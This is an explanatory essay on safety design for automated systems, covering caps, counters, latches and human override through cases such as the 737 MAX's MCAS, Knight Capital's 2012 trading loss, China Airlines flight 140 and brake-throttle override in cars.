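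Capping an insulin pump's delivery rate is not enough to prevent low glucose, because insulin keeps working for hours and moderate doses add up. A cap on *insulin on board*, the amount delivered that has yet to act, limits how much further glucose can fall once the pump stops. Suppose the pump stops when the user's glucose is 120 mg/dL, and it must not fall below 70. That leaves room for a fall of 50, and eating sugar can offset another 100. If each extra unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50, the cap can be (50 + 100) ÷ 50 = 3 extra units. The safe cap depends on what the user can do at the time. If she is asleep and eats nothing, it is 50 ÷ 50 = 1 extra unit.

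This cap has the same weakness as the resetting reference on the MAX. As old insulin is used up, the program can add more. If a unit stays on board for two hours on average, the program adds 1.5 units every hour to keep 3 extra units on board, and her glucose keeps falling by 75 per hour for as long as the sensor is stuck. The cap slows the harm, but something else has to detect the bad sensor.

### Useful caps and harmless caps

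A cap low enough to be harmless can make the function useless. At 108 km/h, a bend with a radius of 500 metres requires a lateral acceleration of 1.8 m/s², so a lane-keeping system capped at 1 m/s² would run wide. An insulin pump limited to 1 extra unit of insulin on board would take about eight hours to bring a real glucose level of 320 mg/dL down to 120 mg/dL. Boeing raised the original cap on MCAS because it needed the system to do more near a stall.

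The cap can vary with conditions, as it did in MCAS. The FAA explains that control surfaces are less effective at low speed, so a larger stabilizer movement there has the same effect as a smaller one at high speed. MCAS takes its command from a table based on angle of attack and Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to that of sound. Aerodynamic force grows roughly with the square of speed, so at half the speed, a movement of 2.4 degrees is needed to have the same effect as 0.6 degrees. This is close to the increase Boeing made, which may be why Boeing thought the low-speed values needed no new analysis.

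The argument is incomplete, however, because the elevators are hinged to the stabilizer and also lose effectiveness at low speed. A stabilizer movement of 2.5 degrees at low speed therefore uses up roughly four times as much of the pilot's elevator control as one of 0.6 degrees at high speed, even if both have the same effect on the aircraft. Designers have to check a variable cap against H − R at every speed. They also have to consider how speed may change after the command, because a stabilizer setting chosen for low speed becomes more powerful if the nose drops and the aircraft accelerates.

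A variable cap also needs a trustworthy measurement of the conditions. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing engineer asked in June 2016, "What happens when we have faulty [angle of attack] or Mach number?" A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. In both crashes, it kept running on a faulty angle of attack. A more cautious design would fall back to its smallest cap whenever it could not confirm the conditions, although the function might then do too little.

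Boeing's *737 max software updates* claims that the revised MCAS can never command more stabilizer than the crew can counteract by pulling back. Boeing achieved this without returning to 0.6 degrees, so a single activation can still be as large as low-speed handling requires, while a limit on the total keeps the pilot in control if activations add up. This seems a reasonable answer to the objection where one full-sized mistake is survivable. Where it isn't, no cap can be both useful and harmless, and the designer has to prevent the mistake by other means or give up the function.

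## Limits on repeated action

A cap on each action does little to limit the total if the action can repeat. The original MCAS limited each command to 2.5 degrees but did not limit the number of commands. It activated 26 times on the Lion Air flight that crashed, according to the trade site AirInsight. At full size, those commands would total 65 degrees, nearly four times the stabilizer's full range of travel on the previous generation of 737.

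### How partial corrections add up

If each command moves the stabilizer by c degrees and the pilot then removes r degrees, the error after n cycles is

n × (c − r)

In the original logic, MCAS reset when the pilot released the trim switch, and according to the FAA a press "of any duration" was enough. With the angle-of-attack reading stuck high, MCAS would have issued only one nose-down command, of up to 2.5 degrees, if the pilot never touched the switch. Tapping the switch for half a second would have removed 0.1 degrees and allowed MCAS to command up to another 2.5 degrees five seconds later.

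The table below uses the hypothetical aircraft from the discussion of size caps, in which a full pull on the column offsets 6 degrees of nose-down stabilizer. The aircraft starts in trim, and the measured angle sticks high. After each command, the pilot trims back 1.5 degrees, feels the nose come up and lets go. The figures are degrees out of trim in the nose-down direction.

| Cycle | Original logic: after MCAS | Original logic: after the pilot trims | Revised logic: after MCAS | Revised logic: after the pilot trims |
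|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the original logic, the pilot removes 60% of every command, but the remaining 40% accumulates. At the trim speeds recorded on the Lion Air flight, each cycle takes about 22 seconds (9.3 for the command, 7.5 for the pilot's trimming and 5 for the wait). The total passes 6 degrees during the fifth command, about 95 seconds after the first began, even though no single command has exceeded its cap.

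The pilot could keep the error at zero by removing all 2.5 degrees every time. She would have to hold the trim switch for 12.5 of every 27 seconds, nearly half her time, for as long as the vane read high, while also flying the aircraft and trying to work out what had failed.

Boeing's safety case relied on this full correction, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had therefore judged several mistaken activations to be no worse than one. The reasoning is valid, since n × (c − r) is zero for any n if r equals c. But the safety of the whole sequence then depends on the pilot fully correcting every activation. Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had not considered repeated activation in its simulator tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

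A gap in Boeing's broader failure analysis made the problem easier to miss. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it covered only the worst combination, in which one side lost its reading and the other gave a false one. Boeing already rated that combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. A single faulty sensor appeared less severe, and nobody had traced its effects through several MCAS cycles. The Joint Authorities panel recommended that the FAA stop accepting one worst case to represent all the others.

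*Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, a document on the US Senate Commerce Committee's website, argues that the design also broke an existing rule that a pilot must be able to readily counteract any probable malfunction. Whether MCAS met that rule depends a good deal on what counts as the malfunction. A pilot could readily counteract one MCAS command, but the malfunction caused by a stuck vane was a series of commands.

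### One activation per event

The right-hand columns of the table show the same pilot with the revised software. In this scenario, both vanes begin to read high together in flight, because otherwise the software's comparison between them would turn MCAS off. MCAS issues one command and then stops, however often she uses the switch. Her first correction leaves the aircraft 1 degree out of trim, and her second removes the rest.

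MCAS can command at most 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement during one high angle-of-attack event. If the pilot presses the trim switch partway through a command, MCAS pauses without resetting that total. Suppose MCAS has moved the stabilizer 1 degree and the pilot trims it back. When she releases the switch, MCAS may continue if the measured angle of attack is still high and still rising, but it can command at most another 1.5 degrees.

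When the angle of attack falls again, MCAS reverses its own movement, and the revised logic accounts for the pilot's correction here too. In the example, MCAS moves the stabilizer back by 1.5 degrees, the amount it has added since she last trimmed. Moving it back by the full 2.5 degrees would leave it 1 degree more nose-up than she had set it.

MCAS can activate again only after the measured angle has dropped far enough below the threshold and then risen past it. Without that margin, a reading that hovered around the threshold could activate MCAS each time it rose past it. The rise must also happen while the flaps are up and the pilot is flying by hand. A vane stuck at a high reading since take-off therefore cannot activate MCAS when the flaps retract, although a faulty vane could in the original design. Boeing removed the five-second wait because the reset before it no longer exists.

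In general, an automated system must not treat a human correction as permission to try again. When a pilot trims against a command, this is evidence that the command was wrong, or at least unwanted, but the original logic treated that input as a signal to start again. Permission should come from a change in the conditions that called for the action, or from a separate control used only to allow another attempt.

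The rule has a drawback in a real approach to a stall. If a pilot trims back a completed MCAS command, the column will feel lighter until the angle of attack falls, because MCAS will not replace the trim she removed. This seems minor, since she can still push the nose down.

Re-arming also relies on the vanes, the parts most likely to give false readings. A false reading that swung far enough in both directions would look like a series of separate events, and MCAS would be allowed one command for each. It would withdraw each command when the reading fell. The checks on the readings should catch most such faults, and the maximum command limit remains in case they don't.

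### Reclosers on power lines

Some automatic systems should try again. A recloser, for example, is a circuit breaker that switches an overhead power line back on after a fault. Many faults on these lines, such as when a branch brushes two wires or lightning makes the current jump across an insulator, disappear once the current stops. If the recloser waits a few seconds and reconnects, customers see a short interruption, and the utility does not have to send a crew.

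A fallen wire doesn't clear itself, and every attempt to restore power makes it live again. Utilities therefore limit the number of attempts, commonly to two or three. If the fault is still there after the last one, the recloser *locks out*, meaning it stays open until someone deliberately resets it.

The right number of attempts depends on how quickly the benefit shrinks with each one. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the remaining temporary faults clear before each attempt. Out of 100 temporary faults, the first attempt would restore power in 50 cases, the second in 25, the third in about 12 and the fourth in only about 6. If the fault were instead a wire lying in a road, the fourth attempt would make it live a fourth time. In dry country, where one spark can start a fire, the utility may prefer to make no attempts.

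If the line stays free of faults for a set time after an attempt, the recloser's count returns to zero, because the fault has apparently cleared. This is a better reason to reset than the one in the original MCAS, but resetting can still defeat the limit if the fault comes and goes. If a loose branch touches the wires every two minutes and the count resets after one, the recloser can keep reconnecting the line indefinitely.

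A crew member who resets a locked-out recloser gives it permission to try again, because the reset control has no other purpose. Ideally, someone has inspected the line first. By contrast, pilots on the 737 MAX used a switch to move the stabilizer, and releasing that switch also re-armed the system they were opposing.

### Knight Capital's missing count

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because its software kept trading on orders that had already been filled. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

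Knight used an automatic router to divide each customer's order, the *parent* order, into smaller *child* orders and send them to exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, had a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders when the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to a different point in the program and did not retest Power Peg.

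In late July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a yes/no order flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician did not copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the parent orders as filled, but that information did not reach the router.

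The router turned 212 parent orders from customers into millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares. That is roughly 19,000 trades per customer order. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of each trade would not have flagged them.

Knight limited the price of each order to within 9.5% of the best price then available. This limit did not apply to these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened, and it was not designed to restrict quantity. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but no software enforced it. Staff watched the account on a monitoring screen that did not show the limit, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

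Knight ended with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. Together, these positions were more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. If they built up at an even pace, they passed the limit within the first second, before anyone watching a screen could have responded.

Knight's engineers made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and further orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

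### The market access rule

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure. It adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of its requirements took effect in July 2011. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, and requires controls reasonably designed to do the following:

- stop orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance
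- stop erroneous orders that exceed price or size limits, either individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates
- ensure that orders comply with other regulations.

The text published by Nasdaq specifies that the threshold controls work by rejecting orders, so a screen that reports an excess after the trades are complete does not satisfy the rule. Brokers must also review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply.

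The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls at the last point before orders left for the market. It suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This check would have caught the fault without knowledge of Power Peg, because it compares only totals. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, according to NYU School of Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

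Ten months earlier, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then changed that desk's system to stop quoting prices after a single trade. It did not consider whether other systems could repeat an error in the same way, and the SEC criticized it for preventing only that exact problem.

### Counters, waits, budgets and latches

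Designers have four common ways to limit repetition. A counter stops a system after a set number of actions, while a cooling-off period makes it wait between them. A cumulative budget limits the total size of the actions. Once triggered, a latch keeps the function off until a person deliberately resets it.

| Method | What it limits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | Number of actions | Actions of unexpected size, or actions that never reach the counter |
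| Cooling-off period | Actions per minute or hour | The total during a long fault |
| Cumulative budget | Total size | Errors that cancel out in the total, or actions not yet recorded |
| Latch | Everything after it is triggered | Harm done before that, and careless resets |

A counter must allow for the largest action and the weakest correction. In the hypothetical aircraft, two commands of 2.5 degrees are survivable even if the pilot corrects almost nothing, but three would total 7.5 degrees and exceed the pilot's limit of 6 degrees. The counter must also be placed where it registers every action; Knight's failed because someone moved it.

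A cooling-off period delays the effects of a fault, which is useful only if someone or something will end the fault in the meantime. If the original MCAS had waited 60 seconds instead of 5, the pilot in the table would have lost control after a little over five minutes instead of 95 seconds. She would have had a better chance of reaching the cutout switches, but the error would still have grown by 1 degree per cycle.

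A cumulative budget comes closest of the four to limiting the harm itself, provided that it measures the right total. For a stabilizer, the net movement matters, because a nose-up movement cancels a nose-down one. Selling one company's shares doesn't fully offset buying another's. If Knight had subtracted its sales from its purchases, its $6.65 billion of unwanted positions would have appeared as $350 million.

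A budget also has to count each order when the system sends it. Knight's position limits, where it had them, did not count orders that it had sent but not yet completed. If a system sends 1,000 orders of $5,000 each per second, and confirmations take one second to return, it will have committed $5 million before the first trade counts toward a $2 million budget.

A system whose budget renews on a schedule can also use two full budgets in quick succession. An AI agent with a daily rate limit, for example, can use all of one day's allowance just before midnight and all of the next day's just after. People also raise budgets for a busy day and forget to lower them. Examiners from FINRA, which supervises American brokers, have found firms with no procedure for restoring thresholds after a temporary increase.

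A latch can hold through a fault of any length, which the other methods cannot do if their counts or budgets renew. But it needs a trigger, often a counter or a budget, and it cannot prevent harm that occurs before it trips. It also removes a function that may be needed later. Its protection depends on the reset procedure as well. A crew that closes a locked-out recloser without inspecting the line may make a fallen wire live again.

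## How hard a person must push before automation yields

A person who disagrees with an automatic system often opposes it through the controls she is already holding. A pilot pushes the control column, or a driver turns the steering wheel, without first having to find a switch or know which system is at fault. This works only if the automation yields once the force on the control is large enough, and the designer has to decide how much force that is.

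Pilots also have a disconnect button on the control wheel, but they might not press it first in an emergency. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), which advises manufacturers on certifying autopilots, gives the example of a collision-avoidance alert, to which the pilot may respond by moving the controls rapidly and forcefully while the autopilot is still on.

### The American rule and the 25-pound example

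The American autopilot rule, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, contains two provisions on override. Under paragraph (l), the autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls. Paragraph (m) covers autothrust, which sets engine power automatically. The crew must be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force, and autothrust may not create a hazard when they do.

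The rule doesn't specify a force. FAA guidance is that the autopilot should disengage under a "significant" force, meaning one consistent with an intention to overpower it. A pilot who bumps the column while getting into her seat should not disengage it. On some aircraft, 25 pounds at the column or wheel has proved suitable outside the approach. The FAA has also accepted higher forces for some approaches, landings and go-arounds (when the crew abandons a landing and climbs away), to reduce accidental disengagement. These values are examples rather than limits, and a sidestick may need different ones.

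The autopilot can also disturb the aircraft when it disengages. Its motor resists the pilot's push until that moment, so when the resistance disappears, the nose may drop further than she intended. Under the rule, disengagement in normal conditions may cause only a minor disturbance that is well within the crew's ability to handle. In rare or failure conditions, the disturbance may be large enough to cause non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not require exceptional skill or strength.

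### Pushing below the threshold

An autopilot that disengages at 25 pounds of force on the controls stays engaged when the pilot applies only 20. When the autopilot has to hold the elevators against a steady load, automatic trim moves the stabilizer to relieve them. If that load is the pilot's 20 pounds of force, the trim works against the pilot.

Suppose each degree of stabilizer movement takes 10 pounds of column force to balance. A pilot wants to descend and pushes with a steady 20 pounds, perhaps without realizing that the autopilot is on. The autopilot resists to stay on its path, and the trim moves the stabilizer nose-up. The trim stops after 2 degrees, when the stabilizer balances her push. The aircraft is still on the autopilot's path, so little seems to have changed. But if she lets go, or the autopilot disengages and she relaxes, the nose pitches up.

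If it takes k pounds to balance one degree and the autopilot disengages at T pounds, the largest error that can build up in this way is

T ÷ k

The force at which the automation disengages also limits how far it can move the trim against the pilot. A threshold of 25 pounds allows 2.5 degrees of trim error, and one of 40 pounds allows 4 degrees. With no threshold, the error can grow until the pilot runs out of strength or the stabilizer reaches its mechanical limit.

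The FAA advises that automatic trim should not oppose the pilot in a way that would cause unacceptable motion once the autopilot disengages. A steady force below the disengagement threshold must not create a hazard, whether the pilot applies it accidentally or to "assist" the autopilot. The same applies to autopilots that never disengage under force, including when the pilot suddenly lets go. The crew should also get an alert, which the FAA calls "bark before bite", if the aircraft has stayed so far out of trim that disengagement could cause a large disturbance.

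### China Airlines flight 140

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, at night. FAA's *China Airlines Flight 140, B1816* describes how the first officer, who was flying by hand, accidentally triggered the go-around levers on the throttles at about 1,000 feet. The engines sped up, and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the go-around mode and return to the path.

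The first officer pushed the column forward and reduced thrust. While doing so he engaged the autopilot, which also went into go-around mode and commanded a climb. His push moved the elevators nose-down, while the autopilot trimmed the stabilizer nose-up. Over about 30 seconds, the stabilizer moved from 5.3 degrees nose-up to its limit of about 12.3 degrees. He pushed harder, and the elevators kept holding the nose down, which hid the growing error.

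The pilot also tried the trim switch on his control wheel, but the autopilot was on, which disabled both the switch and the sound that normally accompanied electric trimming. Pilots looking ahead could not see the trim wheels or position indicators, which were also hard to read in a dark cockpit.

The autopilot disengaged at about 700 feet, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. By then the aircraft was slow, and its automatic stall protection applied full thrust. The A300's engines hang below the wing, so more thrust pushes the nose up. The stabilizer has about three times the surface area of the elevators, and near 570 feet the elevators could no longer counter it, so M exceeded H in the control condition.

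The captain took over at about 510 feet, unaware of the stabilizer's position, and found that pushing fully forward was not enough. He then decided to go around, and the added thrust raised the nose further. The aircraft climbed to about 1,730 feet and reached a pitch of 53 degrees. It stalled and crashed beside the runway, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

### The modification China Airlines had not installed

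In most modes, the A300's autopilot disconnected when a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms (33 pounds) of force to the control wheel. In land and go-around modes, it did not disconnect under any force. A pilot could overpower the elevators in those modes, but the autopilot kept control of the stabilizer. According to the FAA, this design was based on the assumption that crews would not apply long or continuous control inputs with the autopilot engaged.

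Three earlier crews had pushed against their autopilots. In 1985, the crew of an A300 did so while the autopilot was set to hold altitude. In 1989, a captain approaching Helsinki triggered the go-around levers by accident, as at Nagoya, and the nose rose to more than 35 degrees before he recovered with the manual trim wheel. In 1991, the crew of an A310 at Moscow pushed against a go-around they had selected themselves. The nose rose to about 88 degrees, speed fell to 30 knots, and the aircraft climbed and dived four times before the crew regained control.

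Airbus responded in June 1993 with a modification that disconnected the autopilot at 15 kilograms of force in go-around mode above 400 feet. It classed the change as "recommended", and no regulator made it compulsory. China Airlines decided to install it when the flight control computers next needed repair. The stabilizer ran to its limit well above 400 feet, so the modification would have applied. It would probably have disconnected the autopilot early, given how hard the first officer was pushing, though the FAA's account does not include the force he used.

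The crew also made mistakes, and the flight manual warned against what they did. It stated that overriding the autopilot did not cancel its trim orders, and told pilots to disconnect it before changing the flight path by hand. The FAA says the Japanese investigation focused mainly on crew error. But *Causes*, a chapter of the report by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission (AAIC), lists twelve factors, many of which concern the aircraft and the organizations responsible for it. They include the design of the go-around levers, unclear descriptions in the manual, the lack of an active warning, the missing modification, and the failure of Airbus and the French authorities to make it mandatory. This divides the blame more fairly, because pilots had reacted in much the same way four times in nine years and the designers needed to plan for it.

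The Aircraft Accident Commission's *Safety Recommendations* asked France's airworthiness authority to require Airbus to:

- review the override and disconnect functions so that a crew could control the aircraft by applying enough force to the column, at any altitude and in any phase of flight
- consider preventing an abnormal out-of-trim condition during a prolonged override
- study better warnings for a stabilizer that was near an out-of-trim position or had been moving for too long, whether or not the autopilot was on.

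The commission also recommended better training at China Airlines, but doubted that training alone could solve the problem, because people think less clearly under stress and crews rarely use these functions in daily flying. It therefore asked for a review of the automatic flight system that took this behaviour into account.

France ordered the modification in August 1994. In November, the FAA gave operators 10 days to revise their flight manuals and 60 days to make the autopilot disconnect at 15 kilograms of force in land and go-around modes. The accident also contributed to a wider review of autopilot rules, and the present text of § 25.1329 dates from 2006.

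An override can also fail when the person lets go. In September 1993, an Air France Boeing 747 was landing in Tahiti when its automatic system began a go-around. According to the FAA, the pilot held the throttles back by hand and continued the landing. Holding them back did not cancel the automatic go-around, and when one lever slipped out of his hand during the landing, it moved to full forward thrust. With other engines in reverse, the aircraft veered off the runway and came to rest in a lagoon. Everyone got out, four with minor injuries.

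### The column cutout switches on the 737

Boeing's 737 has a different protection against trim that opposes the pilot. Moving the control column operates two cutout switches. The aft switch interrupts automatic nose-down trim when the pilot pulls back far enough, and the forward switch interrupts nose-up trim when she pushes forward. She can still trim in the direction she is pushing or pulling.

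At Nagoya, a forward switch of this kind would have stopped the stabilizer soon after the first officer began to push, provided that the switch worked in go-around mode. The switch can leave the autopilot on and stop the stabilizer only until the column returns, so an accidental nudge has little effect.

MCAS bypassed the aft switch because it had to work while a pilot was pulling. But a pilot also pulls when a faulty sensor makes MCAS push the nose down, so pulling could mean either that MCAS was needed or that it should stop. With the switch bypassed, no amount of force made MCAS yield. The Lion Air first officer's last recorded pulls, of 65 to 93 pounds, were at least twice the force that disconnects an autopilot in the examples above. Paragraph (l) of the American rule covers the autopilot, and MCAS worked only with the autopilot off, so on its face the paragraph did not apply.

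Boeing could perhaps have made MCAS yield to an unusually strong pull, much as the KC-46 tanker's version gave way when pilots pulled back, but on the revised MAX, MCAS still bypasses the cutout switches. The FAA describes a new software copy of these switches, which blocks automatic trim if that trim opposes the elevators by more than a set amount. The software backs up the mechanical switches in case one fails and acts slightly later than they do, but it does not block nose-down trim while MCAS is engaged. A pilot who pulls against a mistaken activation now relies on the limits on MCAS's authority.

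The forward switch still works during MCAS operation. After a high angle of attack, a pilot often pushes the nose down while MCAS is returning the stabilizer nose-up. The switch pauses that movement, and the revised software tracks the pause and completes the return afterwards.

### Fifty newtons at the steering wheel

International car regulations limit the force a driver needs to override steering assistance. An older version of UN Regulation 79 on steering, published by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, provided that the driver could override the assistance at any time by deliberate action, for example to avoid an unforeseen object, but it set no force limit. A later draft would have required designers to suppress "excessive" steering intervention. OICA, the international carmakers' association, asked for objective thresholds instead in its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft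 UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016).

A driver must now be able to override automated steering with no more than 50 newtons of force, or about 11 pounds. The UNECE, a United Nations commission, applies this limit to emergency steering in Regulation 79. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that assist with both steering and speed, sets the same maximum in its original text. Such a system may stay active while the driver steers, as long as her input has priority, and may let her make small corrections, such as steering around a pothole.

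Law Insider's *Overriding force test Sample Clauses* reproduces an override test for automatic steering. The car takes a bend at constant speed with the driver's hands off the wheel. The bend requires 80 to 90% of the maximum sideways acceleration the manufacturer specifies, so the system is near its limit. The driver then steers out of the lane, and the car passes if this takes less than 50 newtons of force. The manufacturer must also document that this holds throughout the system's operating range.

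The evidence that 50 newtons suits drivers is weaker. In a bench study by carmakers and suppliers, all participants found the force easy to handle and suitable for every type of steering function, according to the OICA summary. But this was the industry's own study, and people testing a steering wheel on a bench are ready for the resistance, while a startled driver with one hand on the wheel may not be.

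A carmaker can meet the limit with a motor too weak to resist 50 newtons, or with a stronger motor that reduces its torque when a sensor detects the driver's effort. The stronger motor can steer through tighter bends, but its override depends on the sensor and the software. If the sensor sticks at zero, the motor may keep resisting the driver. Regulation 171 separately requires that system failures remain controllable, so a manufacturer that chooses the stronger motor has to show what happens when the sensor fails.

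### Choosing a threshold

A low force threshold lets people disengage the automation by accident, while a high one prevents some people from overriding it when they try. Suppose that in a million flights, pilots bump the control column 10,000 times and try to override the autopilot 100 times. The figures below are invented, including the share of bumps and override attempts that exceed each threshold.

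| Threshold | Accidental disengagements | Failures to yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pounds | 4,000 | 1 |
| 25 pounds | 500 | 10 |
| 40 pounds | 100 | 30 |
| No disengagement by force | 0 | 100 |

The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. In cruise, the crew can re-engage the autopilot after a bump, so an accidental disengagement might count as 1 unit of harm and a failure to yield as 200. The 25-pound threshold then results in 500 × 1 + 10 × 200 = 2,500 units of harm, the lowest of the four. The 10-pound threshold results in 4,200 and the 40-pound threshold in 6,100.

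Losing the autopilot by accident is more dangerous during an automatic landing. If each accidental loss now counts as 20 units, and the numbers of bumps and overrides stay the same, a 25-pound threshold gives a total of 12,000 units and a 40-pound threshold only 8,000, which favors a higher threshold near the ground. But a failure to yield is also more dangerous there, because the crew has less height in which to recover. If each failure to yield also rises to 1,000 units, the totals are 20,000 at 25 pounds and 32,000 at 40 pounds, so the lower threshold is better again.

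With these numbers, never disengaging is not the best choice in any of the three cases. It becomes the best choice if pilots never try to override the autopilot, because the failures in the last row then disappear and there are no accidental disengagements. The A300's designers assumed something close to this about pilots, and the incidents of 1985, 1989 and 1991 were evidence against it.

Designers can reduce both errors by using duration as well as force. A bump is usually over in a fraction of a second, while the first officer at Nagoya pushed for about half a minute. An autopilot could disengage immediately at 25 pounds, or at 15 pounds held for one second. The delay would matter little in cruise, since a stabilizer moving at MCAS's speed travels only 0.27 degrees in that time. It would matter more in a car, where a steering fault that causes a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² moves the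 car half a metre in the first second, more than half of the 0.85 metres between the car and the line in the earlier lane-keeping example.

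## Giving the brake priority over the accelerator

A floor mat can hold down a car's accelerator while the driver presses the brake, giving the engine computer two conflicting commands. Carmakers give the brake priority because a car that slows down unnecessarily usually does less harm than one that cannot stop. They do this with a *brake-throttle override*, which cuts engine power when the driver brakes, so the brakes don't have to overpower the engine.

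### The crash near San Diego

On 28 August 2009, a Lexus ES350 travelling at very high speed failed to stop at the end of a highway near San Diego, California, and four people died. The driver had served in the California Highway Patrol for 19 years, and the car was on loan.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, inspected the wreck with the county sheriff's department. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2012), they found evidence that floor mats had trapped the accelerator pedal. The mats were stacked and unsecured, and the top one was the wrong type for the car. An earlier customer had reported that the same car sped up on its own to more than 80 mph.

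Heat had destroyed some of the brake parts, so the officer had evidently braked for a long time. Nobody knows whether the officer also tried to shift to neutral or turn off the engine. The car had no brake-throttle override.

Toyota recalled more than 10 million vehicles worldwide in 2009 and 2010 over unintended acceleration, according to Insurance Journal. In 2014 the company paid a $1.2 billion penalty after admitting that it had misled American consumers about the problem.

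### Why braking against an open throttle is hard

For a car, H in the control condition H > M is the force of the brakes, and M is the force of the engine. The brakes can typically overpower the engine if the driver presses hard and keeps pressing. Many drivers don't, because they expect the car to slow as it usually does. They press moderately for a long time, or release the pedal and press again, and both weaken the brakes.

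Moderate braking overheats the brakes if the engine is still driving the car. If the engine delivers 100 kilowatts and the driver brakes just enough to hold a steady speed, the brakes absorb 100 kilojoules every second, ignoring air resistance. Stopping a 1,600 kg car from 100 km/h produces about 620 kilojoules, so the brakes absorb the heat of a complete stop about every six seconds. Hot brakes grip less, which engineers call fade.

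Pumping the brake pedal while the throttle is wide open can use up the power assistance. In most petrol cars, a partly closed throttle creates a vacuum in the engine's intake, which the brake booster uses to multiply the force of the driver's foot. Opening the throttle wide removes most of this vacuum, leaving a small reserve in the booster that a few presses of the pedal can empty. The brakes still work after that, but they may need many times the usual force. Some drivers told NHTSA that their brakes had failed, even though they had managed to stop the car. An open throttle can therefore both raise M and lower H.

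At NASA's request, NHTSA measured how well a six-cylinder 2005 Toyota Camry could brake with its throttle open up to 35 degrees and no vacuum left to assist the brakes. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) reports that at speeds up to 30 mph, 112 pounds of force on the brake pedal slowed the car at 0.25 g, enough to stop it from 30 mph in about 5.5 seconds. This is reassuring at low speeds, but a car at 80 mph has about seven times as much kinetic energy as one at 30 mph, and a fully trapped accelerator pedal would open the throttle wider than the test did.

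### How the override decides

Designs differ between manufacturers, but NHTSA described the general logic:

1. The engine computer continuously reads the positions of the brake and accelerator pedals.
2. If the driver is pressing the brake while the accelerator is down, the computer may check the car's speed, the engine's speed, how far the brake pedal has moved, and which pedal moved first.
3. If these suggest that the driver wants to stop, the computer cuts power, sometimes after a delay of about one second. It can close the throttle, reduce the fuel or, in an electric car, reduce the current to the motor.
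4. It keeps power low until the driver releases the brake or the accelerator comes free.

Closing the throttle also restores the vacuum, so the override both reduces M and protects H.

The second step exists because drivers sometimes press both pedals on purpose. A driver positioning a trailer may hold the car on the brake and then add a little power, and police officers do something similar when they push a stalled car out of traffic. Some drivers of manual cars brake with the toe and tap the accelerator with the heel to match the engine's speed to a lower gear. If both pedals are pressed for less than a second, the car has little time to accelerate, so the computer can ignore the overlap.

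Releasing the brake ends the override, and a trapped accelerator then commands full power again. This resembles the original MCAS, which started again after the pilot released the trim switch. A stricter design could keep power low until the accelerator returned to rest, but a driver with a stuck pedal could then be unable to move the car off a railway crossing. The simpler rule seems acceptable because braking again restores the same protection, whereas each MCAS command could add to the last.

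### The 2012 proposal

In April 2012, NHTSA proposed requiring an override on new cars and light trucks with electronic throttles and loaded weights of up to 10,000 pounds. The proposal combined an equipment requirement with a stopping test.

Under the equipment requirement, the car had to detect a conflict between the pedals and reduce engine force to a controllable level. Manufacturers could leave the override inactive below 10 mph, to allow for trailers and similar uses, but an override already engaged had to keep working as the car slowed to a stop. If the car had a switch to turn the override off, it also needed a warning light, and the override had to come back on at the next start.

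For the stopping test, a driver would hold the accelerator anywhere from a quarter of the way down to the floor and brake from a chosen speed between 30 and 160 km/h. The brake force could not exceed 500 newtons, or 112 pounds. With V as the speed in km/h, the greatest permitted stopping distance in metres was

- up to 100 km/h: 1.05 × (0.10V + 0.0060V²)
- above 100 km/h: 1.05 × (0.10V + 0.0067V²)

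The part in brackets is the limit that already applied to ordinary braking, and the factor of 1.05 allows for the moment before the override engages. At 100 km/h, the limit is 70 metres for ordinary braking and 73.5 metres with the accelerator down. The driver would make six stops, and the vehicle would pass if at least one was within the limit and the override engaged in every stop where it identified a conflict.

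NHTSA had already tested several cars on a track with the accelerator held to the floor. Cars with an override typically needed less than 5% more distance to stop than usual, and at most 15% more. Cars without one needed about 35 to 70% more, and the gap widened when the driver pumped the brake.

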